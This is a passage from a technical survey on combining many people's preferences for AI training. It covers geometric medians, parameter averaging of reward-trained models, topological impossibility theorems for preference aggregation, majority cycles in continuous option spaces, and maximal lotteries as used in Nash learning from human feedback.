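2. Give each favourite a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current point.
3. Move to the weighted average, and repeat until the point stops moving.

The method needs an extra rule in case the current point lands exactly on a favourite, where the weight would be infinite.

Distant favourites influence the geometric median much less than they influence the average. Suppose three people's favourites are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an error in a fourth person's reward model puts their favourite at (100, 100). The average is about (25, 25), while the geometric median is (0.5, 0.5). The median would be the same if the error were ten times as large.

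The geometric median depends on the unit of each dimension. For the first three favourites alone, it is about (0.21, 0.21). If we measure the second dimension in units a tenth of the size, the median moves to (0.45, 0.03) in the old units, while the average stays at (0.33, 0.33). If everyone trades off the dimensions the same way, both medians are efficient, but somebody has to choose the units, and the choice favours some people over others.

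Like the average, the geometric median can be an action that hits an obstacle everyone wants to avoid. If three people want to walk past a pillar at points spaced evenly around it, both are at the centre of the pillar.

### Combining the outputs of several policies

Engineers faced a similar problem when they combined several controllers for one machine. Duell and Udluft (2013), in *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to reduce the risk of running a single bad policy on a gas turbine. With a short list of actions, the policies could vote. On a continuum, almost every policy proposes a different action, so each action would get one vote. The researchers considered five alternatives:

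- the average of the proposed actions
- the coordinate-wise median
- a vote between the cells of a grid
- the proposed action with the most others close to it
- a procedure that repeatedly removes the action farthest from the average until two remain, then averages them or picks one at random

In tests on a simulated turbine and on a motor that had to swing a pole upright, groups of 25 policies were much more reliable than single policies. Every group swung up the pole. All the tested rules gave comparable results.

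But all the policies were trained on the same objective, so differences between them were estimation errors. People who want different things may form separate clusters, and the choice of rule then matters more. With two drivers on the left and three on the right, the rule that looks for nearby actions chooses the right, while the average is 0.2. The nearby-actions rule also needs a definition of "close". Duell and Udluft's definition was so narrow that only nearly identical actions counted. In many dimensions there may be no such actions, and the rule would then have almost no basis for choosing.

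Picking one person's favourite at random avoids the obstacle, but only if the car keeps following that person's choice for a while, because redrawing at every moment would make it swerve. Chourasia and Singla (2019), in *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory*, note a related difference between two methods for short lists of actions. A random-ballot election draws a new voter for each decision, whereas the Bootstrapped Q-learning algorithm draws one member of its group and follows it for a whole episode.

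### Choosing a curve over time

A person's preferred action can be a whole curve, such as a temperature for every moment of the day. *Aggregation of Continuous Preferences in One Dimension* (Del Pia, Knop and colleagues, 2024) studies how to combine voters' continuous curves, with values between 0 and 1, into one continuous curve for the group. Each voter's dissatisfaction depends on the gap between their curve and the group's, either averaged over time or measured at its widest. The group's curve can be chosen to minimise the voters' total dissatisfaction or that of the least satisfied voter.

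If we measure each voter's cost as the gap between the chosen curve and their favourite, averaged over time, then the curve with the lowest total cost is the median of the favourites at each moment. In one example, two voters want constant values of 0.5 and 0.75, and a third wants a value that rises steadily from 0 to 1. The median curve stays at 0.5 until the third voter's curve reaches it, follows that curve up to 0.75, and stays there. Its total cost is 0.41, compared with 0.5 for a constant 0.5. If we instead minimize the largest gap that any voter has at any moment, one optimal curve lies halfway between the highest and lowest favourites at each moment.

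Both cases are easy because we can solve each moment separately. We can't do this if we minimise the worst-off voter's average loss over time, because a smaller loss in the morning can make up for a larger one in the afternoon. Del Pia and colleagues show that a version of this problem in which the curves switch between 0 and 1 is NP-hard. They also give efficient methods for several cases where every curve is a straight line.

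The median at each moment is a coordinate-wise median with infinitely many coordinates, so it has the same weakness. Suppose three people share a heater, and each wants it at full power during a different third of the day and off otherwise. At every moment two of them want it off, so the median is off all day. If each person's loss is the average gap between the heater's power and the power they want, all three prefer this to running the heater at one-third power all day, because their loss is 0.33 rather than 0.44. If large gaps bother them disproportionately and their loss is the average squared gap, the losses are 0.33 and 0.22, and all three prefer one-third power.

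### Averaging the parameters of models

A neural network's parameters are a list of numbers, so we can also average the models that represent different people. If a reward model is linear in its parameters, averaging the parameters averages the reward functions exactly, so all the difficulties with units apply here too. For other networks, averaging the parameters is not guaranteed to average the reward functions.

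Averaging the parameters of two policies can give a useless policy even when the two behave identically. Let *r*(*x*) be *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. A network that computes *r*(*x*) − *r*(−*x*) returns *x* for every input. Its two internal units have input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1, and the network still returns *x*. But averaging the two sets of parameters gives all zeros, so two people who both want a policy that returns *x* would get one that always returns 0.

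*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by starting every model from the same pre-trained network. The method trains one copy on each reward and then takes a weighted average of the copies' parameters. The weights can be chosen after training, so for two rewards, two training runs are enough to produce a range of compromises. Training directly on weighted sums of the rewards requires a new run for each set of weights.

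The method relies on a working hypothesis, similar to Jensen's inequality, that the averaged model scores at least as high on every reward as the separate models do on average. Researchers have to check by experiment whether this holds in the region between the trained models.

Averaging parameters did about as well as training on weighted sums of the rewards in many of Rame and colleagues' tests on text, images and a simulated walking robot. In two summarisation tasks, they measured how far the available compromises fell short of an ideal point, where lower is better. Averaging scored 0.367 and 1.176, and training on weighted sums scored 0.340 and 1.186. Averaging did worse when the rewards were less alike, and they expect it to be less effective when rewards are fully opposed. This is a serious limitation for combining people's preferences, because a good compromise is most needed when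 people strongly disagree.

### When averaging parameters matches adding rewards

Rame and colleagues also work out a simple case in which averaging parameters finds the best model for a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose that near the trained models, reward *i* falls from its maximum at parameters θᵢ by ηᵢ times the squared distance from θᵢ. The sum of the rewards with weights μᵢ is then highest at

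(Σ μᵢηᵢθᵢ) / (Σ μᵢηᵢ).

This is an average of the models, but its weights depend on the curvatures ηᵢ as well as on μᵢ. The thermostat formula *k*/(1 + *k*) is the case with one dimension, equal μ's, and curvatures of 1 and *k*. A plain average matches an equally weighted sum only if the curvatures are equal.

If curvature varies by direction, there may be no single average that is best. The room example shows how large the loss can be if we treat temperature and brightness as two parameters. The best point on the line between the two favourites gives a mean value of −2.5, while (0.9, 0.1) gives −0.9. This gap of 1.6 is the maximum that Rame and colleagues' bound allows when curvatures differ by a factor of up to 9.

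One remedy is to train each model on a mixture of the rewards. Suppose *k* is 3 in the thermostat example, so the sum of the rewards is highest at 0.75. Averaging the favourites gives 0.5. Instead, we can train one model with weights of 0.7 on Ana's reward and 0.3 on Ben's, and the other with the weights reversed. Their best settings are then 0.56 and 0.88, which average 0.72. *Bone Soups* (2025) introduced this approach for language models, and *Merge and Guide* (2025) gives a theorem that favours it for two quadratic rewards with unequal curvatures.

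*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) similarly mixes two models, one favouring aggressive driving and the other realism, to generate dangerous traffic situations for testing self-driving cars. The paper proves that, if the rewards are smooth and strongly concave near the trained models, the loss from averaging parameters is at most a constant times the squared distance between the models.

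In their tests, averaging parameters gave better compromises than averaging the vehicles' paths. But Rame and colleagues found that averaging outputs worked slightly better for image captions, although it required running both models. According to an approximation by Nie and colleagues, averaging parameters works better than averaging outputs if the error between the models curves upward steeply enough to outweigh the benefit of averaging diverse outputs.

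### Similar preferences are not enough

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a case in which averaging clearly failed. They simulated two teachers who judged a running robot on the same two objectives, with weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). They fitted a reward model to each teacher's comparisons, trained a policy on each reward model from the same initial parameters, and averaged the two policies' parameters.

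| Share of teacher B's policy | Return for teacher A | Return for teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

For both teachers, the equal mixture achieves only about a third of the return of the 0.2 and 0.8 mixtures. The teachers had similar goals, so disagreement between them probably doesn't explain the drop. Adikari and colleagues suggest that averaging works only if training keeps the models in a connected region of good parameters. The models are more likely to stay in such a region if they start from a capable pre-trained network, as Rame and colleagues' did. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) also warns that a merged policy can do badly on every objective if the separate models differ too much.

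Another approach changes the training so that averaging models' parameters is the same as averaging their outputs. This holds for tangent-space models, which are linear approximations around the starting network. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports smoother trade-offs between helpfulness and verbosity with this approach.

A comparison in *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) doesn't settle whether averaging parameters is as good as training on the weighted sum. The scores below are weighted sums of rewards on three language tasks, scaled so that higher is better.

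| Task and reward weights | Averaged parameters | Trained on the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver (0, 1) | 0.960 | 0.651 |
| Beaver (0.3, 0.7) | 0.651 | 0.680 |
| Summary (0, 0, 1) | 0.970 | 0.983 |
| Summary (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.618 | 0.574 |
| Assistant (0, 0, 1) | 0.909 | 0.902 |
| Assistant (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.680 | 0.830 |

When all the weight is on one reward, both methods amount to training on that reward, so their scores should be about the same. On the Beaver task, however, they are 0.960 and 0.651. Differences between training runs or settings can therefore be larger than most of the differences between the methods. The scores for training on the weighted sum also come from single runs.

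## Requiring small changes in preferences to have small effects

Averaging can choose an option that nobody wants, but a small change in one person's input changes the average only slightly. This is useful for learned preferences because they always contain some error. A rule with this property is *continuous*, meaning we can keep the change in its output as small as we like by keeping the changes in its inputs small enough.

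Continuity is harder to achieve when a rule uses only ordinal information. Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, traced the difficulty to the shape of the space of ordinal preferences.

### Preferences as directions

Suppose Ana and Ben again have to choose a temperature and a brightness for a room. At any setting, a smooth preference function has a *gradient*, an arrow pointing in the direction in which the function rises fastest. Doubling the function doubles the arrow's length but doesn't change its direction. Chichilnisky's model therefore rescales every arrow to length 1, keeping only the directions.

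If the function is linear, the direction is the same at every setting, so one point on a circle represents the whole preference. Someone at 0° wants a warmer room and doesn't care about brightness, someone at 90° wants only more light, and someone at 180° wants a colder room. With three dimensions the directions form a sphere, and with more they form a higher-dimensional sphere.

A rule takes one direction from each person and returns a direction for the group. Chichilnisky's theorem is that, with at least two people and two dimensions, no rule has all three of these properties:

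- *Continuity*, as defined above.
- *Anonymity*: if people exchange directions, the outcome stays the same.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone has the same direction, the group has it too.

*Topological social choice* (Lauwers, 1999) compares these conditions with Arrow's. Unanimity is weaker than Arrow's version because it applies only when everyone's preferences are identical, while anonymity is stronger than Arrow's requirement that there be no dictator. Continuity replaces Arrow's condition that the collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two.

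Allowing more complicated preference functions doesn't help. A rule for all smooth functions would also have to work for linear ones. The group's direction at any one setting would then give us a rule for directions with the same three properties.

### The proof for two people

Under the obvious rule, which averages the arrows and stretches the result back to length 1, a small change in preferences can reverse the group's direction. Suppose Ana's direction is 89° and Ben's is −89°. They disagree about brightness, but both would like the room slightly warmer, so the group's direction is 0°. If each direction turns by two degrees, to 91° and −91°, the group's direction flips to 180° and the room gets colder. If the arrows are exactly opposite, they cancel and the rule gives no answer.

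Averaging the angles themselves, measured from 0° to 360°, only moves the jump. Directions of 1° and 359° are nearly identical, but their average is 180°.

Every other anonymous rule that respects unanimity must also jump somewhere:

1. Hold Ben's direction at 0° and turn Ana's once round the circle. If the rule is continuous, the group's direction moves without jumping and ends where it started, so it makes a whole number of turns, *d*. This number can be zero, or negative if the group turns the other way.
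2. By anonymity, holding Ana at 0° and turning Ben also produces *d* turns. Turning Ana and then Ben therefore produces 2*d*.
3. Now let Ben start a little before Ana finishes, then earlier still, until they turn together. The number of turns can't jump as we adjust the timing, and it is always a whole number, so it remains 2*d*.
4. By unanimity, when they turn together the group turns with them, exactly once. So 2*d* = 1, which no whole number satisfies.

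The rescaled average illustrates the conflict. When Ben stays at 0° and Ana turns, the group's direction turns half as fast as hers. This would require *d* to be one half, and the jump makes up the missing half turn.

With *n* people the equation is *nd* = 1, which is also impossible. The same argument works in higher dimensions using the *degree* of the rule, which counts how many times the group's direction covers the sphere.

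### Giving up anonymity

Two of the three properties are easy to combine. A rule that always returns 0° is continuous and anonymous, and a rule that always follows Ana is continuous and respects unanimity. Lauwers gives a less extreme rule without anonymity. If *p* and *q* are Ana's and Ben's arrows and *s* is the distance between their tips, the group's direction is that of

*s* · *p* + (2 − *s*) · *q*.

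Ben has more weight when the two nearly agree, and Ana has more when they strongly disagree. When their arrows are opposite, *s* is 2 and the group's arrow points the same way as Ana's. Whatever direction Ana chooses, Ben can turn the group at most 30° away from it, while Ana can turn the group in any direction.

Some inequality of this kind is unavoidable. Without anonymity, Ana and Ben can have different numbers of turns, but unanimity still requires the numbers to add up to 1, so at least one of them isn't zero. When that person's direction goes once round the circle, the group's direction passes through every point on it. Chichilnisky (1983), in *Social choice and game theory*, concludes that under any continuous rule that respects unanimity, someone can bring about any outcome by reporting a suitable direction, whatever the others report.

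### Contractible spaces

The impossibility depends on the range of preferences people might have. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox* (Chichilnisky and Heal, 1983) proved that rules with all three properties exist if and only if the space of preferences is *contractible*, meaning that we can shrink it continuously to one of its points without leaving the space. A disc is contractible because we can pull every point straight towards the centre, but a circle isn't, because its points would have to cross the empty middle or tear apart. The theorem applies to connected spaces built from finitely many pieces of each dimension.

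Any convex space is contractible, and averaging works there. In other contractible spaces, the average may fall outside the space, but a continuous map can bring it back. For example, if nobody wants the room colder or darker, all directions lie between 0° and 90°. The average of two arrows then falls inside the quarter-circle, and stretching it to length 1 returns it to the curve. The arrows can't cancel, so small changes in them never make the result jump. Lauwers shows that other maps back to the curve also satisfy the three conditions, including one that favours the preference at one end. Contractibility therefore guarantees that a rule meeting the three conditions exists, but not that the rule is fair in other ways.

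Chichilnisky and Heal's theorem concerns rules for every possible number of people. *On the Topological Social Choice Problem* (Weinberger, 2002) later showed that even a rule for one fixed number of people requires contractibility, if the space is equivalent to a finite number of pieces. *Topological aggregation of preferences* (Candeal, Chichilnisky and Induráin, 1994) found the same condition for a continuum of people.

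Contractibility doesn't always protect against estimation error, though. Removing a single direction from the circle makes it contractible, and Lauwers cites Geoffrey Heal's interpretation of this as a limited agreement that nobody wants to move in that direction. If the removed direction is 0°, averaging the angles from 0° to 360° is continuous. But directions of 1° and 1° average to 1°, while 1° and 359° average to 180°. A two-degree error can therefore put Ben's estimated direction on the other side of 0° and move the average by 179°.

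### Keeping the scale

Preference functions that keep their scales form a convex space, because the average of two functions is another function. Averaging them is continuous and anonymous, and it respects unanimity. It also limits the effect of errors in the learned functions. If every learned function is within ε of the true one at every option, the learned average is within ε of the true average at every option. The option with the highest learned average then falls at most 2ε short of the best true average, since the learned average can overestimate the chosen option by at most ε and underestimate the best one by at most ε.

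This guarantee covers the average value, but not the option chosen or any one person's share. Suppose three people have linear functions with gradients of length 1, and the room's settings can move by one unit in any direction. The true gradients point to 0° for Ana, 119° for Ben and 241° for Clara. They nearly cancel, but their sum points to 0°, so Ana gains 1 and the others lose about 0.48 each. If errors of two degrees put Ben at 121° and Clara at 239°, the sum points to 180°, and Ana loses 1 instead, even though the total is only 0.06 lower than it could have been.

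The scales are still arbitrary, as they were for the sums in the thermostat example, and removing them from the group's function brings the impossibility back. *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?* (Huang, 2008) argues that this removal is the true source of the problem. On the options from 0 to 1, the functions *x*/*n* and −*x*/*n* both approach zero, or total indifference, as *n* grows. But *x*/*n* always ranks higher options above lower ones, while −*x*/*n* does the reverse. Two group functions can therefore be almost equal and still rank every pair of options in opposite ways.

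Huang proves that a continuous, anonymous rule can combine people's ordinal preferences into a numerical function for the group that ranks one option above another whenever everyone does. For each person, the rule scores an option by the volume of options that person ranks below it, with a correction for regions of indifference. It then averages the scores across people. If the option space is bounded and there are no such regions, the average is the Borda score for comparisons drawn uniformly from the whole space. The function changes continuously with people's preferences, but the ranking derived from it can still jump.

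Cardinal information doesn't remove the obstruction if the group's function must also have a standard scale. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* (Chichilnisky, 1983) studies functions scaled so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. With three options, the possible lists of values form a closed loop of six segments, from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and back. This loop is a bent circle, so the same proof applies.

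For example, if Ana's values are (1, 0, 0) and Ben's are (0, 1, 1), every option totals 1. If Ben's third value drops to 0.99, the rescaled total is (1, 1, 0), and the second option ties for best. If his second value drops to 0.99 instead, the rescaled total is (1, 0, 1), and the second option is worst.

Chichilnisky proves that for any finite number of options from three up, no continuous, anonymous rule respects unanimity. With a countably infinite list of options, the space of preferences becomes contractible and such rules exist, but each is a limit of rules that violate unanimity on finite lists. This helps little with a continuum of options, because the impossibility applies again when a computer represents the continuum by a finite sample.

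### Should a rule be continuous?

Lauwers defends continuity as a requirement for options that vary continuously, such as directions or temperatures. We can't observe these exactly, and a rule shouldn't depend too heavily on errors that nobody can detect. This reasoning doesn't apply to candidates in an election, because there is no small change from one candidate to another.

Sometimes, however, people want a jump. In the example of the drivers and the obstacle, a continuous rule that can steer left or right must also steer into the obstacle for some combination of preferences between the two. Switching sides abruptly is much safer. Jumps may also be rare. If two people's directions are independent and uniformly random, they come within two degrees of being opposite only about 1% of the time. Systematic disagreement can make nearly opposite directions more common.

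We might also try to avoid the theorem by letting the group be indifferent between all options when the arrows cancel. In *Social choice and game theory*, Chichilnisky objects that this leaves the group without a decision. It also fails to avoid the theorem if indifference counts as far from every direction, because a continuous rule that respects unanimity could then never produce indifference.

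The answer changes if we also change the *topology*, which specifies which preferences count as close to each other. If no two different preferences count as close, every rule is continuous. Huang reports that Jones, Zhang and Simpson obtained a continuous rule for linear preferences in 2003 by allowing the group's direction to approach indifference. Lauwers describes an earlier proposal by Le Breton and Uriarte, under which every direction counts as close to indifference. The rescaled average is then continuous, even as it passes from 0° through indifference to 180°. Chichilnisky disputed one of their examples in *Social choice and the closed convergence topology*. These changes remove the contradiction, but the recommendation still reverses from warmer to colder when Ana and Ben move from ±89° to ±91°.

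Lauwers notes that the only assumption Chichilnisky and Heal's results need about the topology is that linear preferences count as close when their directions are close in the ordinary sense. This is natural if the concern is estimation error in a gradient.

### Jumps in finite data

No finite set of observations can distinguish a jump from a very steep slope, but the conflict doesn't depend on that distinction. Suppose Ana and Ben report their directions to the nearest degree. Under any anonymous rule that respects unanimity, there must be some pair of reports for which changing one person's direction by one degree turns the group's direction by at least 90°.

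To see why, suppose every one-degree change turned the group by less than 90°. Changing Ana's report by a degree, then Ben's, and then undoing both changes would turn the group by less than 360° in total. Since the group ends where it started, the total must be a whole number of turns, so it is zero. This lets us reorder Ana's and Ben's steps without affecting the total, and we reach the contradiction 2*d* = 1 as in the continuous proof. If people report to a hundredth of a degree instead, some change of a hundredth of a degree must still turn the group by at least 90°. A steep continuous rule has the same problem, so the designer can only choose where the sensitive region lies.

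Similar conflicts arise when the options form a short list. Huang describes a 1987 result by Baigent that requiring similar preferences to lead to similar outcomes conflicts with anonymity and unanimity. Lauwers reports that Baryshnikov derived Arrow's theorem in 1993 by representing the set of rankings as a sphere, which is not contractible. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) replaces continuity with a monotonicity condition for rankings that may include ties. It represents the allowed rankings as a geometric shape and proves that a rule can exist only if every connected part of the shape is contractible.

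Economists have surveyed the field several times since Lauwers, and *Topological aggregation, the twin paradox and the no show paradox* (2016) lists surveys up to 2011. It also proves that no continuous rule on a sphere can guarantee that the group's preference moves closer to a preference someone already holds when that preference gains another supporter. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (2025) uses related mathematics to find which links in a network of people make their preferences inconsistent. Little work seems to apply these theorems to learned reward models. Measuring how nearly people's gradients cancel in these models could show which decisions are most sensitive to errors in the fit.

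## Majority voting over a continuum, and lotteries as a way out

Majority voting doesn't need a common unit for measuring people's preferences, because it only counts how many people prefer one option to another. When the options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, the median of people's favourite options beats every alternative. In two or more dimensions there is usually no such option, so whichever one the group chooses, some majority prefers another.

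### Plott's symmetry condition

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when an option can survive every majority vote. His result applies when the number of people is odd, their preference functions are differentiable, the option isn't on the edge of the option space, and it is the favourite of at most one person and everyone else has a nonzero gradient there. Such an option can be undefeated only if it is exactly one person's favourite and the other people form pairs whose gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

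The two-dimensional case shows why. A small step away from the option benefits people whose gradients point partly in that direction and hurts those whose gradients point partly the other way, along with the person already at their favourite. If no small step in any direction wins a majority against the option, any line through it that avoids the gradients must have equally many of them on each side. As the line rotates past one gradient, that gradient changes sides, so the counts stay equal only if an opposite gradient changes sides at the same moment.

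If everyone prefers options closer to their favourite, the condition is also sufficient. Each pair's favourites then lie on a straight line through the option, on opposite sides of it, so no other option is closer to both. For three people, all three favourites must lie on one line. Moving one favourite slightly off the line leaves no undefeated option. Learned favourites always contain some error, so they will almost never satisfy the condition.

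With an even number of people, a point in the plane that no majority can beat can survive small errors in their favourites. For example, if four people's favourites are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, that point is where the diagonals cross, and small errors only move it a little. In three dimensions, however, the two diagonals usually don't cross, so there is no such point.

### A majority cycle in the plane

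Ana, Ben and Clara have to choose a temperature and a brightness for a room. Their favourites are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), and each prefers settings closer to their own favourite. The table gives the distance from each person's favourite to four possible settings.

| Setting | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.29), the centroid | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
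| (−0.1, 0.45) | 0.46 | 1.19 | 0.73 |
| (1.15, 1.15) | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.71 |

Ana and Ben prefer (0.5, 0) to the centroid. Ana and Clara prefer (−0.1, 0.45) to (0.5, 0). Ben and Clara prefer the centroid to (−0.1, 0.45). Each vote goes two to one, and together the three votes form a cycle.

Ben and Clara could move the group from (−0.1, 0.45) to (1.15, 1.15) instead of returning to the centroid. All three people would then be farther from their favourites than at the centroid, even though a majority approved each of the three moves.

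In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that majorities can lead a group anywhere in this way. His theorem assumes that:

- the options are all the points of a space with at least two dimensions
- everyone prefers options closer to their favourite in Euclidean distance
- people vote honestly between two options at a time, and a simple majority decides
- no option is undefeated

A finite sequence of majority votes can then lead from any option to any other, so whoever chooses the order of the votes can choose the outcome.

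Norman Schofield proved a version in 1978 that requires only differentiable preference functions. He also gave a condition under which the sequence can be a continuous path. If the directions in which a majority approves a small step from a point don't all lie on one side of some plane through that point, a series of small approved steps can reach any nearby point. Jeffrey Banks later found mistakes in some of Schofield's proofs and corrected them.

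### What happens to an optimiser

A training program might repeatedly propose a new policy and adopt it if most people's reward models give it a higher value than the current one. If every policy loses a majority vote to some other policy, there is always another change the program would adopt, so it has no natural place to stop. A later policy isn't necessarily better than an earlier one, even though a majority preferred each change.

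Most training methods take small steps, and in the plane this keeps the path fairly close to the triangle formed by the three favourites. For example, directly below the side between Ana's and Ben's favourites, a small step wins only if it moves the setting closer to Clara's favourite.

This protection disappears in three dimensions. With three people, the gradients usually point in independent directions, so we can choose how much a small step changes each person's value. One step might raise Ana's and Ben's values by one small unit each and lower Clara's by ten. A second could raise Ana's and Clara's by one and lower Ben's by ten, and a third could raise Ben's and Clara's by one and lower Ana's by ten. A majority approves each step, but the three steps together lower each person's value by eight units.

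McKelvey's theorem guarantees that such a path exists, but not that an optimiser will follow it. A program that proposes changes at random might take a long time to find the path. A program could also reject any proposal that everyone finds worse than an earlier policy, but it could still cycle among the remaining policies.

### The uncovered set and larger majorities

Some options are stronger candidates than others even when all of them can lose. Option A *covers* option B if A beats B and every option that beats A also beats B. The *uncovered set* contains the options that no other option covers. In the example, the centroid covers (1.15, 1.15) because everyone prefers the centroid.

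McKelvey showed in 1986 that, if people prefer closer options, the uncovered set is small when the favourites are nearly symmetric. A median line is a line with no more than half of the favourites strictly on either side of it, and *r* is the radius of the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Every uncovered option lies within 4*r* of that circle's centre. (In more dimensions, planes and balls replace lines and circles.) If the favourites meet Plott's condition, *r* is zero. In the triangle, *r* is 0.29, so the uncovered options lie within a circle of radius 1.16 around the centroid, which is larger than the triangle.

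Checking whether an option is covered requires comparing it with every other option. On a continuum, a program can only approximate the uncovered set, for example with a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A different remedy is to require more than a simple majority. In 1988 Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved that, under certain conditions, no proposal can win 64% of the votes against the average of the voters' favourite options. Each voter must prefer options closer to their favourite, and the group must be large enough for a density to describe how the favourites are spread. This density must be concave over a convex region, which rules out separate clusters.

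The proof is geometric. The people who prefer a proposal to the average are those whose favourites lie beyond the plane halfway between the two. The average lies on the other side of that plane. For a concave density, any half-space that contains the average also contains more than a fraction 1/*e*, or about 36.8%, of the people. At most 63.2% can therefore vote for the proposal. If the favourites are spread evenly over a convex region with *d* dimensions, the limit is

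1 − (*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d*,

which is 55.6% in two dimensions and rises towards 63.2%. Caplin and Nalebuff extended the 64% result in 1991 to log-concave densities, which include the bell curve.

Three separate favourites don't have a concave density, and the centroid of their triangle loses with 67% of the votes against it. Without a condition on how favourites are spread, the majority needed grows with the number of dimensions. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that, for any continuous and convex preferences on a compact convex set with *d* dimensions, some option is undefeated if a proposal needs more than *d*/(*d* + 1) of the votes. For an embedding with 768 dimensions, that threshold is 99.87%, which is close to unanimity.

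A larger required majority also favours whatever is already in place. If 60% of people want to replace the current policy, a 64% rule keeps it. Many policies may be undefeated, and the group can get stuck at any of them.

### How often cycles occur

If cycles are rare in practice, a single reward model could still represent most majority preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no vote is tied, some reward function agrees with every majority vote if and only if there is no cycle. It also proves that any longer cycle implies a cycle of three options, so checking every group of three is enough to rule out cycles.

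To estimate how often cycles occur, they first considered three responses. People can rank three responses in six ways, so a population can be described by the share of people who hold each ranking. When they drew these shares at random, with every combination equally likely, about 6% of the populations had a cycle.

With many responses, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain. For example, suppose three annotators each rank all the responses in random order. Any three responses then form a cycle with probability 1/18. If there are 300 responses, we can divide them into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of these groups forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

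Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for the *Luce model*, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the weights stay between two positive limits, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

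This theorem keeps the number of annotators fixed. Everyone in the Luce model draws from the same weights. For any fixed list of responses with different weights, enough annotators would therefore make every majority favour the response with the higher weight, and the cycles would disappear. The theorem shows that a small panel will produce cycles when it judges many responses, but not that a large population's disagreements are cyclic.

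A cycle also matters less if one option beats everything in it. In one example, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so a Condorcet winner exists. In the Luce model, however, a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, its probability is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses makes a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely.

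None of these figures measures real annotators. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur in real data. They don't report how common cycles are in the comparisons that developers use for training, and published measurements seem to be lacking. Ordinary training data can rarely show how common they are, because detecting a cycle requires many people's answers for all three pairs, and distinguishing a 51% majority from an even split takes about 10,000 answers.

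### Maximal lotteries

If every option loses to some other option, the group can still choose at random with a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who developed it systematically.

The definition uses a game between two players who each choose an option. The first player's payoff is the majority margin

M(*y*, *z*) = P(*y* over *z*) − P(*z* over *y*),

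where *y* is their own option and *z* is the opponent's. The second player receives the negative of this amount. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy of the game: a set of probabilities for which the first player's expected payoff is at least zero whatever the opponent does.

A cycle of three options has a simple solution. Let A beat B by a margin of *a*, B beat C by *b*, and C beat A by *c*. The probabilities are

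- *b*/(*a* + *b* + *c*) for A
- *c*/(*a* + *b* + *c*) for B
- *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*) for C.

Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Against an opponent who always plays A, for example, the lottery gains *c* when it selects C and loses *a* when it selects B. The expected gain and loss are both *ac*/(*a* + *b* + *c*), so they cancel. In the room example, every margin in the cycle is 1/3, so if these three settings were the only options, each would have probability 1/3.

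Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium selects a single option with certainty exactly when that option is a Condorcet winner. At worst, following majorities can lead to an option that everyone likes less than some other option. A maximal lottery never includes such an option, because moving its probability to the better one would produce a lottery that beats the original.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a preference cycle among three actions to compare lotteries with reward models. Each of three types of people cares about only one of the three pairs of actions. If the types are equally common, the lottery gives each action a probability of one third. If one type makes up 30% of people and the others 35% each, the probabilities change only to 30%, 35% and 35%. A policy that maximises a pooled Bradley-Terry reward would choose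 one action with certainty, and a tiny change in the population can change which one it chooses.

However, maximal lotteries can also change abruptly when a few votes shift. Suppose A beats B and C beats A, each with 60% of the votes, and B beats C with 51%. The lottery gives B and C a probability of about 48% each, and A about 5%. If B's share against C falls from 51% to 49%, C becomes the Condorcet winner and B's probability drops to zero.

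### Nash learning from human feedback

For a short list of options, a linear program finds a maximal lottery. Munos and colleagues adapted the idea to language models, which have too many possible responses to list. They first train a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It doesn't give each response a score, so it can represent cycles. Unlike a pooled reward, its ideal estimate for a pair doesn't depend on which other responses appear in the data. With limited data, its accuracy still depends on which pairs people compared.

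The goal is a policy whose responses beat any other policy's at least half the time. Munos and colleagues add a penalty of τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base model and prove that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches the equilibrium by repeating these steps:

1. Mix the current policy π with the base model μ. The mixture's probability for a response *y* is proportional to π(*y*)^(1−ητ) · μ(*y*)^(ητ), where η is the step size.
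2. Use the preference model to find how often each response would beat a response from the mixture.
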